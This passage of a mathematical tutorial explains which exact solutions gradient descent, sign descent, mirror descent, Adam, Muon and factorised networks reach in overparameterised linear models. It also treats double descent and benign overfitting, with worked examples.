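whereas the least-norm fit requires equality. Poggio and colleagues treat the two solutions as one, but this is true only under a condition. For independent patterns, they coincide exactly when no coefficient in $C^{-1}y$ has the opposite sign to its label. A coefficient with the wrong sign means that the unit is spending weight to hold a response down to 1 when the inequality would let it be larger.

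Both label choices in the running example pass the test, with coefficients $\tfrac59$ and $\tfrac59$ for labels $(1, 1)$, and 5 and $-5$ for $(1, -1)$. If we double the second pattern to $(1.6, 1.2, 0)$ and give both patterns the label $+1$, the least-norm fit is $(1, -\tfrac12, 0)$, with coefficients 1.67 and $-0.42$. The maximum-margin solution is $(1, 0, 0)$, which is shorter and gives the second pattern a response of 1.6.

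Perpendicular patterns always pass, because each coefficient is the label divided by the pattern's squared length. Random patterns with far more inputs than examples are nearly perpendicular, so they usually pass too. Lai and colleagues credit Hsu and colleagues (2021) with showing that the two solutions coincide in high dimensions. In that case, training a linear classifier with squared error or logistic loss leads to the same boundary, but logistic loss takes much longer.

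## Which solutions do other training methods choose?

If the only constraint on a two-input unit is that the pattern $(1, 3)$ must produce a response of 1, the exact solutions form the line $w_1 + 3w_2 = 1$. Different training methods end at different points on this line, even if they all start from zero. Gradient descent ends at $(0.1, 0.3)$, the least-norm solution. Sign descent changes every weight by the same amount in each step, up or down depending on the sign of its gradient, and ends at $(0.25, 0.25)$ if the steps shrink. Coordinate descent that always updates the weight with the largest gradient never changes the first weight, so it ends at $(0, \tfrac13)$.

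| Solution | Euclidean norm | Largest absolute weight | Sum of absolute weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0.1, 0.3)$ | 0.316 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| $(0.25, 0.25)$ | 0.354 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| $(0, \tfrac13)$ | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

Each solution has the smallest value in one column. The largest absolute weight is the max norm, and the sum of absolute weights is the $\ell_1$ norm.

All three methods are forms of steepest descent. Among steps of a given size, they take the one that lowers the loss fastest, but they measure size with different norms. With one pattern $x$, every gradient is a multiple of $x$, so each method keeps moving along a single direction $d$, the vector of norm 1 that makes $x \cdot d$ largest. Starting from zero, the method must therefore end at $w = d/(x \cdot d)$, whose norm is $1/(x \cdot d)$. Any exact solution $v$ satisfies $1 = x \cdot v \le \|v\|\,(x \cdot d)$, so no exact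 solution to this single constraint has a smaller norm than $w$, as measured by the method's own norm.

The steps of sign descent have to shrink because their size doesn't depend on the error. With a fixed step of 0.1, the response in the example goes from 0.4 to 0.8, and then alternates between 1.2 and 0.8 forever. Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, prove that for one pattern, sign descent converges to the solution with the smallest max norm if the step sizes go to zero but their sum is infinite.

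### Mirror descent

With several constraints, the row-space argument for gradient descent extends to a family of methods called mirror descent. We choose a potential $\psi$, a smooth and strictly convex function of the weights, and apply the gradient step to $\nabla\psi(w)$ instead of to $w$:

$$\nabla\psi(w_{\text{new}}) = \nabla\psi(w) + \eta X^T r.$$

With $\psi(w) = \tfrac12\|w\|^2$, $\nabla\psi(w)$ is just $w$, and this is gradient descent.

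Suppose training starts at the minimum of $\psi$, where $\nabla\psi(w) = 0$. Every step adds a sum of patterns to $\nabla\psi(w)$, so if the weights converge to an exact solution $w_\infty$, then $\nabla\psi(w_\infty) = X^T a$ for some coefficients $a$. Let $v$ be any other exact solution. A strictly convex function lies above its tangent planes, so

$$\psi(v) > \psi(w_\infty) + (X^T a)\cdot(v - w_\infty) = \psi(w_\infty) + a^T(Xv - Xw_\infty) = \psi(w_\infty).$$

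The last step holds because $Xv$ and $Xw_\infty$ both equal $y$. Mirror descent therefore ends at the exact solution with the smallest potential.

Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, proved this for any loss that is smallest only when the response is exactly right. They also showed what happens from another starting point $w_0$. Mirror descent then minimises the Bregman divergence,

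$$D_\psi(w, w_0) = \psi(w) - \psi(w_0) - \nabla\psi(w_0)\cdot(w - w_0),$$

which is the gap between $\psi$ at $w$ and its tangent plane at $w_0$. For gradient descent this is half the squared distance from the start. As with gradient descent, using one pattern at a time changes nothing. Varma and Hassibi credit the result for stochastic mirror descent jointly to Gunasekar and colleagues and to a 2019 paper by Azizan and Hassibi.

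The potentials $\sum_i |w_i|^p$ with $p > 1$ form a family that connects the three solutions in the table. For the pattern $(1, 3)$, the weights end in the ratio $1 : 3^{1/(p-1)}$. They are $(0.036, 0.321)$ for $p = 1.5$, $(0.1, 0.3)$ for $p = 2$ and $(0.228, 0.257)$ for $p = 10$. In the ResNet-18 experiments that Varma and Hassibi recount, the potential based on the $\ell_{10}$ norm did best on new images among potentials like these.

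Another common potential is $\sum_i (w_i \log w_i - w_i)$, for positive weights. Its gradient is $\log w_i$, so each step multiplies a weight instead of adding to it. The minimum is at $(1, 1)$ rather than zero, and training from there keeps $w_2 = w_1^3$ because the second input is three times the first. Training ends at $(0.537, 0.154)$. This method is biased toward weights near 1, and it lowers the second weight further because the second input is stronger, so lowering its weight reduces the response faster.

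### Preconditioning

To precondition gradient descent is to multiply the gradient by a matrix before each step. If the matrix is a fixed $Q^{-1}$, with $Q$ symmetric and positive definite, then

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\, Q^{-1}X^T r.$$

This is mirror descent with $\psi(w) = \tfrac12 w^T Q w$, so from zero it ends at $w_Q$, the exact solution with the smallest $w^T Q w$. The learning rate affects only the speed. In the example, dividing the second gradient by 3 makes the two weights grow equally, so gradient descent ends at $(0.25, 0.25)$, the exact solution that minimises $w_1^2 + 3w_2^2$.

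The end point can depend on the learning rate if the preconditioner changes during training. Natural gradient descent, for example, uses the inverse of the potential's curvature matrix at the current weights. For tiny steps it follows mirror descent. With the logarithmic potential, however, one step with $\eta = 0.05$ from $(1, 1)$ goes to $(0.85, 0.55)$, where the relation $w_2 = w_1^3$ no longer holds. Tiny steps from there end at $(0.551, 0.150)$ instead of $(0.537, 0.154)$. Gunasekar and colleagues found that momentum can also change the end point when it is added to $w$ rather than to $\nabla\psi(w)$, unless the potential is quadratic.

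Some methods apply a nonlinear function to the gradient. *Dual Space Preconditioning for Gradient Descent in the Overparameterized Regime* (Ghane, Akhtiamov and Hassibi, 2026) shows that such a method ends at the same point as gradient descent if its steps remain sums of patterns. Two common examples are gradient clipping, which shortens long gradients, and normalised gradient descent, which divides the gradient by its length plus a constant. Both multiply every entry of the gradient by the same factor, so they change the length of a step but not its direction.

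Ghane and colleagues also give a case where the end point changes. The pattern $(1, 2)$ must produce a response of 0, and training starts at $(1, 1)$. Gradient descent ends at $(0.4, -0.2)$. They add a second term to each step, a copy of the gradient with every entry moved towards zero by 1, or set to zero if it is smaller than that. For learning rates between about 0.093 and 0.130, training ends at

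$$\tfrac15\,(2 + 2\eta,\ -1 - \eta),$$

which is $(0.44, -0.22)$ for $\eta = 0.1$. The extra term is zero once the error is small, and from then on the method is plain gradient descent. By that time, though, it has moved the weights off the line that gradient descent would have followed, by an amount that depends on the learning rate.

### Steepest descent with several constraints

Steepest descent in a given norm reaches the smallest solution in that norm when there is one constraint, but not always when there are several. Suppose the patterns $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(0, 1, 2)$ must both give a response of 1. The exact solutions are $(1 - t,\ 1 - 2t,\ t)$, and the one with the smallest max norm is $(\tfrac12, 0, \tfrac12)$.

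Sign descent misses it, even with tiny steps from zero. At first all three weights rise together, and at $(\tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac13)$ the second response is already correct. The first is still too small, so the third weight keeps rising and pushes the second response above its target, and the second weight starts to fall. At $(\tfrac5{12}, \tfrac14, \tfrac5{12})$ the two errors pull the third weight equally in opposite directions. From there it alternates between up and down, rising at a fifth of the speed of the first weight, and training ends at

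$$(\tfrac59, \tfrac19, \tfrac49).$$

The largest weight is 0.556, not 0.5. Gradient descent does reach $(\tfrac12, 0, \tfrac12)$, even though it is unrelated to the max norm, because that is also the least-norm solution here.

Steepest descent in a given norm can miss the solution that is smallest in that norm, because the residuals change direction during training. Each step is the steepest direction for a different combination of patterns, and the final weights are the sum of these steps. The solution is smallest in the chosen norm only if this sum is also the steepest direction for some single combination. This holds when the map from gradients to steps is linear, because the sum of the steps is then the step for the sum of the gradients. Linear maps correspond to quadratic norms, such as the Euclidean norm. Taking the signs of the gradient is not linear, so this argument does not apply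 to sign descent.

Gunasekar and colleagues demonstrated the failure with a smoother norm, the $\ell_{4/3}$ norm, which is the sum of $|w_i|^{4/3}$ raised to the power $\tfrac34$. In their example, the input $(1,1,1)$ must give the output 1, and $(1,2,0)$ must give 10. The end point depended on the step size, and even in the limit of tiny steps it was not the solution with the smallest norm. If every weight changes in only one direction as an $\ell_1$ penalty weakens, a tiny-step version of coordinate descent follows the penalised solutions to the one with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm. If some weights reverse direction, the two paths differ.

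### Adaptive methods

AdaGrad, RMSProp and Adam adjust the step size for each weight separately. They divide each entry of the gradient by a running measure of how large that entry has been, so weights with small gradients still take sizeable steps. Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017), in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, found a case in which the end point has a simple formula. If

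$$X\,\text{sign}(X^T y) = c\,y$$

for some number $c$, all three methods, started from zero, end at weights proportional to $\text{sign}(X^T y)$.

The first gradient is proportional to $X^T y$. Dividing each entry by its own size leaves only the signs, so after one step the weights are a multiple of $\text{sign}(X^T y)$. The condition then makes the unit's responses a multiple of $y$, so the residuals are too, and the next gradient is again proportional to $X^T y$. The same thing happens at every step. (The argument leaves out a small constant that these methods add to the denominator to avoid division by zero.)

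A single pattern always meets the condition. For $(1, 3)$, the signs are $(1, 1)$ and $c = 4$, so the weights are $(0.25, 0.25)$. The running example does not meet it, because weights $(1, 1, 0)$ give responses of 1 and 1.4. The third weight in that example never gets a gradient, so an adaptive method that fits both constraints still ends at $(1, \tfrac13, 0)$.

Wilson and colleagues used the formula to construct a classification problem on which adaptive methods fail. The labels are $\pm1$, with $+1$ slightly more common. The first input equals the label, and the next two are always 1. Each example with label $+1$ also has one input that is zero for every other example, and each example with label $-1$ has five. The condition holds with $c = 4$, so every weight ends at $\pm\tfrac14$ or zero. Only the first three inputs, each with weight $\tfrac14$, contribute to the response to a new example.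 That response is 0.75 if the label is $+1$ and 0.25 if it is $-1$, so the unit classifies every new example as positive.

The least-norm solution classifies new examples correctly. With 60 positive and 40 negative training examples, its response is 0.99 to a new positive example and $-0.94$ to a new negative one. It puts a weight of 0.97 on the first input, which helps classify every example, and very little weight on inputs that occur only once. An adaptive method gives both kinds of input equal weight.

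Wilson and colleagues also trained four deep networks on images and text, and adaptive methods did worse on new data even when their training loss was as low or lower. They suggested that practitioners reconsider using adaptive methods, but Adam and its variant AdamW became the standard optimisers for training large language models. The constructed example shows that adaptive methods can choose a bad exact fit, but it was designed with one useful input among many useless ones. If the true weights in the $(1, 3)$ example were $(0.25, 0.25)$, the adaptive methods would find them and gradient descent would not.

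Adam's behaviour in regression still has no complete description. Ghane and colleagues studied a simplified version that replaces each gradient entry $g_i$ with $g_i/(\epsilon + |g_i|)$. This is nearly sign descent early in training, when gradients are much larger than $\epsilon$, and nearly gradient descent near the end, when they are much smaller. In a test with 100 patterns and 200 weights, the solution it reached changed with the learning rate, though the distance from gradient descent's solution hardly changed. No fixed norm can describe a method like this, because minimizing the norm would give the same solution at every learning rate.

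### Muon in regression

Muon is a newer optimiser for weight matrices, which developers have used to train language models with up to a trillion parameters. It replaces every nonzero singular value in the gradient's singular value decomposition, $G = U\Sigma V^T$, with 1, so the step is $UV^T$. Without momentum, this is steepest descent in the spectral norm, the largest singular value of a matrix.

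In ordinary regression, this doesn't change the end point. Suppose several linear units share the same inputs and their weights form the columns of a matrix $W$, with constraints $XW = Y$. The gradient is $X^T$ times a matrix of errors, so each of its columns is a sum of patterns. The columns of $UV^T$ are combinations of the columns of $G$, so they are sums of patterns too. The row-space argument therefore still applies, and if Muon starts from zero and converges to an exact fit, every unit has its least-norm weights. This $W$ also has the smallest spectral norm of any exact fit, because adding null-space parts to its columns can't reduce the norm.

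Qu and colleagues proved the one-pattern case, again with shrinking steps. They describe the result as the solution with the smallest spectral norm. Its formula, $yx^T/\|x\|^2$ with one row per unit, is the same as for gradient descent. Ghane and colleagues proved that a smoothed version of Muon's update converges to the same solution as gradient descent for any number of independent patterns.

Muon reaches a different solution when each constraint involves the matrix as a whole instead of its response to a pattern. Take a $2 \times 2$ matrix with the single constraint $2W_{11} + W_{22} = 1$. Gradient descent from zero ends with diagonal entries 0.4 and 0.2. Muon, with exact singular values and shrinking steps, raises both diagonal entries equally until each is $\tfrac13$. Its solution has a spectral norm of $\tfrac13$, compared with 0.4 for gradient descent.

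*The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (Beneventano, Abdelmoneum and Poggio, 2026) argues that Muon tends towards solutions with equal singular values, as in this example. In the paper's experiments on recovering a matrix from a few linear measurements, gradient descent with steps of matching size did not reproduce Muon's results. The paper's theorem is weaker support for the claim, because it describes a process that keeps moving among exact solutions after the error is zero, whereas Muon's gradient vanishes there. In the regression problem $XW = Y$ that the paper analyses, Muon's steps never enter the null space.

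The choice of optimiser may also matter when training continues from existing weights. Qu and colleagues show that, for one new pattern, sign descent makes the correction with the smallest max norm and Muon makes the one with the smallest spectral norm. They also trained two language models with 561 million parameters, one with Adam and one with Muon, and then continued training each on new text, once with Adam and once with Muon. For the model first trained with Adam, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, fell to 71.0% of its earlier value with Adam and 71.9% with Muon. For the model first trained with Muon, it fell to 73.9% with Adam and 71.6% with Muon. Each model improved more with its original optimiser, which Qu and colleagues attribute to the optimisers' different biases. The results fit that explanation, but the proof covers only a single linear layer and a single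 example.

### Separable classification

The results are simpler for classification with logistic or exponential loss when some weight vector gives every pattern the correct sign. In this case, Gunasekar and colleagues proved that steepest descent on the exponential loss, in any norm and from any starting weights, reaches the largest margin measured in that norm, as long as the steps aren't too large. The same claim fails for regression, but it holds here because the weights grow without limit, which makes the early steps negligible.

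AdaGrad is an exception even here. Its sums of squared gradients stay finite, so the early gradients permanently affect the step sizes, and the final direction can depend on the start and the learning rate. Adam gradually discounts old gradients. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) shows that Adam without its stability constant favours a large max-norm margin, and that Muon with exact singular values favours a large spectral-norm margin. The result covers networks with smooth activation functions in which scaling all the weights by a factor scales the output by a power of that factor. It assumes that the learning rate decays and the direction of the weights converges, and it guarantees only that this direction satisfies the first-order conditions for the largest margin, which a direction with a smaller margin can also satisfy.

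Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, studied Muon as people run it in practice. To save time, this version approximates the singular value step. It divides the gradient by its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) plus a stability constant $\epsilon$, usually $10^{-7}$, and then applies a polynomial five times. In separable classification, the gradient tends to zero. Once it is much smaller than $\epsilon$, the division no longer normalises it, and the polynomial is nearly linear close to zero. The update becomes a multiple of the ordinary gradient, so Muon ends at the same largest-margin direction as gradient descent.

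That can take a very long time. Near zero, the standard polynomial multiplies its input by 3.4445, so five applications multiply it by about 485. The update looks like gradient descent only when the gradient is around $10^{-10}$ or smaller, and few training runs reach gradients that small. Similarly, Gronich and Vardi leave out Adam's constant because in practice it is usually negligible throughout training.

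Removing the constant $\epsilon$ from Muon does not restore the spectral margin either. In the $2 \times 2$ example, now as a classification problem with one training example, the direction with the largest spectral margin has equal diagonal entries, while gradient descent's direction has them in the ratio 2 to 1. Five applications of the standard polynomial without $\epsilon$ give a ratio of about 0.62 to 1. The polynomial's outputs keep jumping around 1 instead of settling there, and here the singular value that started larger ends up the smaller of the two. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu prove that a gentler cubic polynomial recovers the spectral margin if the number of applications grows with the logarithm of training time.

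Small batches add a further complication for sign descent, though not for gradient descent, because the sign of an averaged gradient is generally not the average of the signs. Li, Tang and Zou (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient*, analyse sign descent, Muon and related methods on small random batches. For methods without momentum, their worst-case analysis guarantees correct classification only if each step uses all the data. Momentum brings the margin close to its largest value, and larger batches or longer averaging bring it closer. Variance reduction, a correction that periodically computes the full gradient, recovers the full-batch result exactly, but more slowly. They also construct data on which the method has a quite different bias when it uses one example per step, without momentum or variance reduction.

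### Weights that are products

The choice of solution also depends on how a model stores its weights. In a diagonal linear network, each weight is a product of adjustable factors, with no mixing between inputs. A convenient two-factor version is

$$w_i = u_i^2 - v_i^2 = (u_i + v_i)(u_i - v_i).$$

All the $u_i$ and $v_i$ start at the same value $\alpha > 0$, so every weight starts at zero. The unit still computes a weighted sum of its inputs and can represent the same functions as before.

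Let $g = X^T r$, and apply gradient descent to $u$ and $v$ with tiny steps. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = 2u_i g_i, \qquad \frac{dv_i}{dt} = -2v_i g_i.$$

Each factor grows or shrinks in proportion to its size, so $u_i = \alpha e^{2s_i}$ and $v_i = \alpha e^{-2s_i}$, where $s_i$ is the total of $g_i$ over time. Hence

$$w_i = 2\alpha^2 \sinh(4s_i), \qquad \text{or} \qquad \text{arcsinh}\!\left(\frac{w_i}{2\alpha^2}\right) = 4s_i.$$

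The vector $s$ is a sum of patterns. The left side of the second equation is therefore a function of the weights that always equals a sum of patterns, just like $\nabla\psi(w)$ in mirror descent. Integrating it gives the potential

$$\psi(w) = \sum_i \left[ w_i\,\text{arcsinh}\!\left(\frac{w_i}{2\alpha^2}\right) - \sqrt{w_i^2 + 4\alpha^4} + 2\alpha^2 \right],$$

and the network ends at the exact solution that minimises it.

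If $\alpha$ is large, $w_i/2\alpha^2$ is small and arcsinh is nearly linear, so the potential is close to $\|w\|^2/4\alpha^2$ and the network finds the least-norm solution. If $\alpha$ is very small, arcsinh grows only logarithmically, and the potential is roughly $\log(1/\alpha^2)$ times the sum of absolute weights. The network then approaches the solution with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm, which is usually sparse, with few nonzero weights. For the pattern $(1, 3)$, the shift between these two solutions happens over a modest range of starting values.

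| Starting value $\alpha$ | Final weights |
|---|---|
| 1 | $(0.100, 0.300)$ |
| 0.3 | $(0.081, 0.306)$ |
| 0.1 | $(0.029, 0.324)$ |
| 0.01 | $(0.001, 0.333)$ |

Factors that start small have to grow many times over before they produce much of a response. The stronger input's factor grows exponentially at three times the rate of the weaker input's, so it fits the constraint while the weaker input's factor is still small. Factors that start large hardly need to change, so their growth rates stay nearly constant and the weights follow ordinary gradient descent.

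*Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (Bartolomaeus and Rauhut, 2026) gives the corresponding formulas for any number of factors. With $w_i = u_i^3 - v_i^3$ and a starting value of 0.1, the final weights are $(0.002, 0.333)$, which are much sparser than the weights obtained with squares.

In real training, each finite step multiplies $u_i$ by $1 + 2\eta g_i$ and $v_i$ by $1 - 2\eta g_i$. Their product therefore shrinks by the factor $1 - 4\eta^2 g_i^2$, whereas it stays at $\alpha^2$ in the limit of tiny steps. The network ends up roughly where a tiny-step network would if each input had its own, smaller starting value, with the largest reductions for inputs with large gradients. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut prove more generally that, under full or stochastic gradient descent, the final weights minimise a potential of the same kind with perturbed starting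 values, and that the perturbation vanishes as the step size goes to zero. They bound the resulting error by a multiple of the step size, while an earlier analysis needed exponentially small steps.

Splitting weights into factors does not always favour sparsity. In a fully connected linear network, the first layer is a matrix $B$ that mixes all the inputs, and later layers combine its outputs. The gradient for each row of $B$ is a weighted sum of patterns, so training does not change the null-space part of $B$. If $B$ starts near zero and the later layers stay moderate in size, the network's overall weights have almost no null-space part, so an exact fit is close to the least-norm solution. For the pattern $(1, 3)$, this network gives roughly $(0.1, 0.3)$ however small its initial weights are, while the diagonal network gives $(0, \tfrac13)$.

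### Matrix factorisation

A fully connected network can have a different preference if the constraints concern individual entries of its overall weight matrix, as in matrix completion, where the task is to fill in a matrix from some of its entries. The matrix is written as a product, $W = UV^T$, and gradient descent trains $U$ and $V$. In 2017 Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that if training starts very close to zero and takes tiny steps, it finds the exact solution with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. A small nuclear norm usually goes with low rank, much as a small $\ell_1$ norm goes with few nonzero weights. Their 2018 paper reports that Li and colleagues proved the conjecture for measurements that nearly preserve the size of every low-rank matrix.

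The link with diagonal networks is exact in a special case. For a symmetric factorisation $W = UU^T$, gradient descent with tiny steps gives

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = 2(GW + WG),$$

where $G$ is a sum of the measurement matrices, weighted by the current errors. If all these matrices are diagonal and $W$ starts diagonal, each diagonal entry changes exactly like $u_i^2$ in a diagonal network. In general, though, the measurement matrices do not commute, so the result depends on the order in which the errors push $W$, not only on the total push. *Mirrorless Mirror Descent* (2020) points out that no potential then describes the process, which rules out the proof used for diagonal networks.

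In 2020 Razin and Cohen showed that the trouble goes beyond the proof: in some cases factorisation minimises no norm at all. Suppose three entries of a $2 \times 2$ matrix are known and one is free:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} t & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The Euclidean, nuclear and spectral norms are all smallest at $t = 0$. But every exact solution has determinant $-1$, and gradient descent with tiny steps, started with both factors at the same small multiple of the identity, can't get there. From this start $U^TU$ and $V^TV$ stay equal, so $V = RU$ for some orthogonal matrix $R$. The equation for $U$ is then $dU/dt = GRU$, where $G$ is now minus the gradient with respect to $W$, and the determinant of $U$ changes at a rate proportional to itself. It can never cross zero. The same goes for $V$, so the determinant of $W$ stays positive:

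$$W_{11}W_{22} > W_{12}W_{21}.$$

As training brings the loss towards zero, the right side approaches 1 and $W_{22}$ approaches 0. The free entry $W_{11}$ must therefore grow without limit, and every norm of the matrix grows with it. Meanwhile, the second singular value of $W$ tends to zero, so $W$ approaches rank one even though every exact solution has rank two. For example, the matrix with rows $(100, 1)$ and $(1, 0.01)$ has rank one and misses the requirements by only 0.01, and a larger free entry allows a smaller miss.

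## When does the least-norm solution predict well on new inputs?

The constraints fix a linear unit's responses only within the row space, so how well it predicts elsewhere depends on where the data come from. The usual model treats the patterns as independent random draws from one distribution, and the required responses as true linear responses plus noise:

$$y = Xw_{\text{true}} + e.$$

The entries of $e$ are independent, with mean zero and variance $s^2$. New inputs come from the same distribution as the patterns, an assumption that the next section drops. The excess risk of a weight vector is then the expected squared difference between its response to a new input and the true response. (This leaves out the noise in the new response, which no weights can predict.)

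### Lost signal and absorbed noise

Multiplying the responses by the pseudoinverse gives $w_* = X^+Xw_{\text{true}} + X^+e$, so the error in the weights is

$$w_* - w_{\text{true}} = -(I - X^+X)\,w_{\text{true}} + X^+e.$$

One part of this error is lost signal, the null-space part of the true weights, which the least-norm solution sets to zero. The other part is absorbed noise, the least-norm fit to $e$ alone. Statisticians call the contributions of these two parts to the risk squared bias and variance, respectively.

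Suppose the true weights in the running example are $(1, \tfrac13, 2)$ and the measured responses are 1.1 and 0.9 instead of 1 and 1. The least-norm solution is $(1.1, 0.033, 0)$. The lost signal is $(0, 0, 2)$ and the absorbed noise is $(0.1, -0.3, 0)$. If the inputs in new patterns are independent, with mean zero and variance 1, the excess risk is the squared length of the error, which is $4 + 0.1$.

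Inputs like these are isotropic, meaning that they vary equally in every direction. For isotropic training patterns we can work out the average of both parts. The null space has $N - P$ of the $N$ dimensions and no preferred orientation, so on average it contains a fraction $1 - P/N$ of the squared length of the true weights. The expected squared length of the absorbed noise is $s^2$ times the sum of the diagonal entries of $C^{-1}$. For normally distributed inputs with variance 1, each of these $P$ entries averages $1/(N - P - 1)$. Writing $r^2$ for the squared length of the true weights and $g$ for $N/P$, the excess risk of a large unit is therefore close to

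$$r^2\left(1 - \frac1g\right) + \frac{s^2}{g - 1}, \qquad g > 1.$$

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) proved in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* that this limit also holds for inputs that aren't normally distributed, as long as they are independent and identically distributed with tails that aren't too heavy. If there are fewer weights than patterns, there is no null space, and least squares has an excess risk of $s^2 g/(1 - g)$.

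The table uses $r^2 = 1$ and $s^2 = 0.25$.

| Weights per pattern, $g$ | Lost signal | Absorbed noise | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 2.50 | 2.59 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.93 |

A unit that outputs zero for every input has an excess risk of $r^2 = 1$. With 1.1 weights per pattern, the least-norm solution's excess risk is much higher.

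### Double descent

As the number of weights grows, the risk in the table climbs to a peak near $N = P$ and then falls. Textbooks describe a U-shaped risk curve, in which a model first improves with size and then overfits. Belkin and colleagues found that in neural networks and random forests, risk falls a second time once the model is large enough to fit the training data exactly, and they called this pattern double descent. Hastie and colleagues showed that least squares is enough to produce it.

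The peak occurs because $C$ has small eigenvalues when $P$ is close to $N$, and these make the weights that fit the noise very large. Adding inputs makes the patterns more distinct, so the unit can fit the same noise with a shorter weight vector. But the row space also becomes a smaller share of weight space, so the unit loses more of the signal. With the numbers in the table, the error beyond the peak is lowest at $g = 2$, and the unit beats a constant output of zero only for $g > \tfrac43$. If the noise variance is at least $r^2$, an exact fit never beats a constant output of zero.

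The same formula implies that training on more data can make predictions worse. A unit with 1,000 inputs has an excess risk of 0.75 after fitting 500 patterns and about 2.6 after fitting 909, because it has to fit the noise in the extra 409 patterns with few degrees of freedom left.

The second fall in risk doesn't favor large models here, since the smallest unit in the table has the lowest risk. But the formula assumes that the unit receives every relevant input. Hastie and colleagues also consider a unit that receives only some of them, so that the signal from the others acts as extra noise. Suppose the missing inputs carry a fraction $(1 + g)^{-2}$ of the signal, so that their share falls as the unit gains inputs. With the same $r^2$ and $s^2$, the lowest risk is then 0.93 with fewer weights than patterns, and 0.84 beyond the peak, at about three weights per pattern.

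In another of their models, every input is a noisy reading of a few hidden variables that determine the response. More inputs then give a better estimate of those variables, just as more thermometers give a better estimate of one temperature. Beyond the peak, the risk falls steadily as the number of inputs grows.

### What many weak inputs do with the noise

With isotropic inputs, a large excess of weights makes the noise nearly harmless but also loses nearly all of the signal. A unit can avoid both harm from noise and loss of signal if a few strong input directions carry the signal and a great many weak ones carry almost none of it.

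Take 100 patterns, one strong input with variance 1, and 10,000 weak inputs with variance 0.001 each. The true weight is 1 for the strong input and 0 for the rest, and the noise variance is again 0.25. The correlation matrix is the sum of a strong part and a weak part. Because there are so many weak inputs, their activities in any two patterns are almost perpendicular, and in each pattern they have a squared length of about $10{,}000 \times 0.001 = 10$. So

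$$C \approx x_{\text{s}}\,x_{\text{s}}^T + 10\,I,$$

where $x_{\text{s}}$ lists the strong input's activity in the 100 patterns. This is the matrix that ridge regression on the strong input alone would use, with a penalty of 10. The least-norm solution therefore gives the strong input a weight of about 0.91, as if somebody had chosen that penalty. It spreads what is left of the responses, which is mostly noise, over the 10,000 weak weights. In a new input, the weak activities are nearly perpendicular to those in every training pattern, so these weights hardly affect the response.

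The excess risk is about 0.013, although the unit reproduces all 100 noisy responses exactly. The shrunken strong weight contributes 0.008 of this, noise in that weight 0.002, and the weak weights 0.003. With only 200 weak inputs, the noise would add about 0.25 to the excess risk.

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this happens in general. Let $v_1 \ge v_2 \ge \dots$ be the variances of the inputs along the eigenvectors of their covariance matrix. Two effective ranks describe the directions that remain after setting aside the $k$ strongest:

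$$r_k = \frac{\sum_{i>k} v_i}{v_{k+1}}, \qquad R_k = \frac{\left(\sum_{i>k} v_i\right)^2}{\sum_{i>k} v_i^2}.$$

(Here $r_k$ is unrelated to the signal strength $r^2$.) Both ranks equal $M$ if $M$ directions remain with equal variances, and both are close to 1 if one direction dominates.

Let $k^*$ be the smallest $k$ for which $r_k$ is at least a certain constant times $P$. Bartlett and colleagues proved that the noise adds an excess risk of

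$$s^2\left(\frac{k^*}{P} + \frac{P}{R_{k^*}}\right),$$

up to constant factors, provided $k^*$ is less than some fixed fraction of $P$. Otherwise the noise costs at least a constant times $s^2$. They call a sequence of problems benign if $r_0/P$, $k^*/P$ and $P/R_{k^*}$ all tend to zero as $P$ grows. A small $r_0/P$ keeps the built-in penalty from swamping the strongest signal. A small $k^*/P$ means many patterns for each strong direction, and a small $P/R_{k^*}$ means far more weak directions than patterns.

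In the example with 10,000 weak inputs, $r_0 = 11$ and $r_1 = R_1 = 10{,}000$. If the unspecified constant is at most 100, then $k^* = 1$ and the three ratios are 0.11, 0.01 and 0.01. Isotropic inputs fail on the first ratio because their $r_0$ is $N$, which is larger than $P$.

If the variances are a fixed infinite list, the conditions for a benign problem are very narrow. Variances of $k^{-\alpha}\log^{-\beta}(k+1)$ qualify only if $\alpha$ is exactly 1 and $\beta$ is greater than 1. The conditions are much easier to meet in a large but finite space. There, the strong variances can fall off exponentially if every direction also has the same small amount of added variance, as it would if each input had its own measurement noise. The number of directions must then grow faster than $P$, and the added variances must total much less than $P$, though not exponentially less. Bartlett and colleagues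 regard this finite case as the typical one.

The theorem was motivated by deep networks that fit noisy labels exactly and still predict fairly well, but it is not presented as an explanation of them. A very wide network can behave almost like a linear function of its weights during training. Even then, the quantities that serve as inputs don't meet the theorem's requirement that inputs be combinations of independent components.

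### Do the inputs have to be Gaussian?

The proof by Bartlett and colleagues covers inputs that are linear combinations of independent components and have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. Hastie and colleagues studied a case without independent components. They passed random vectors through a one-layer network with random weights and used its outputs as inputs to the linear unit. When the network's nonlinearity was suitable and the true weights had no preferred direction, the limiting risk matched that of isotropic inputs.

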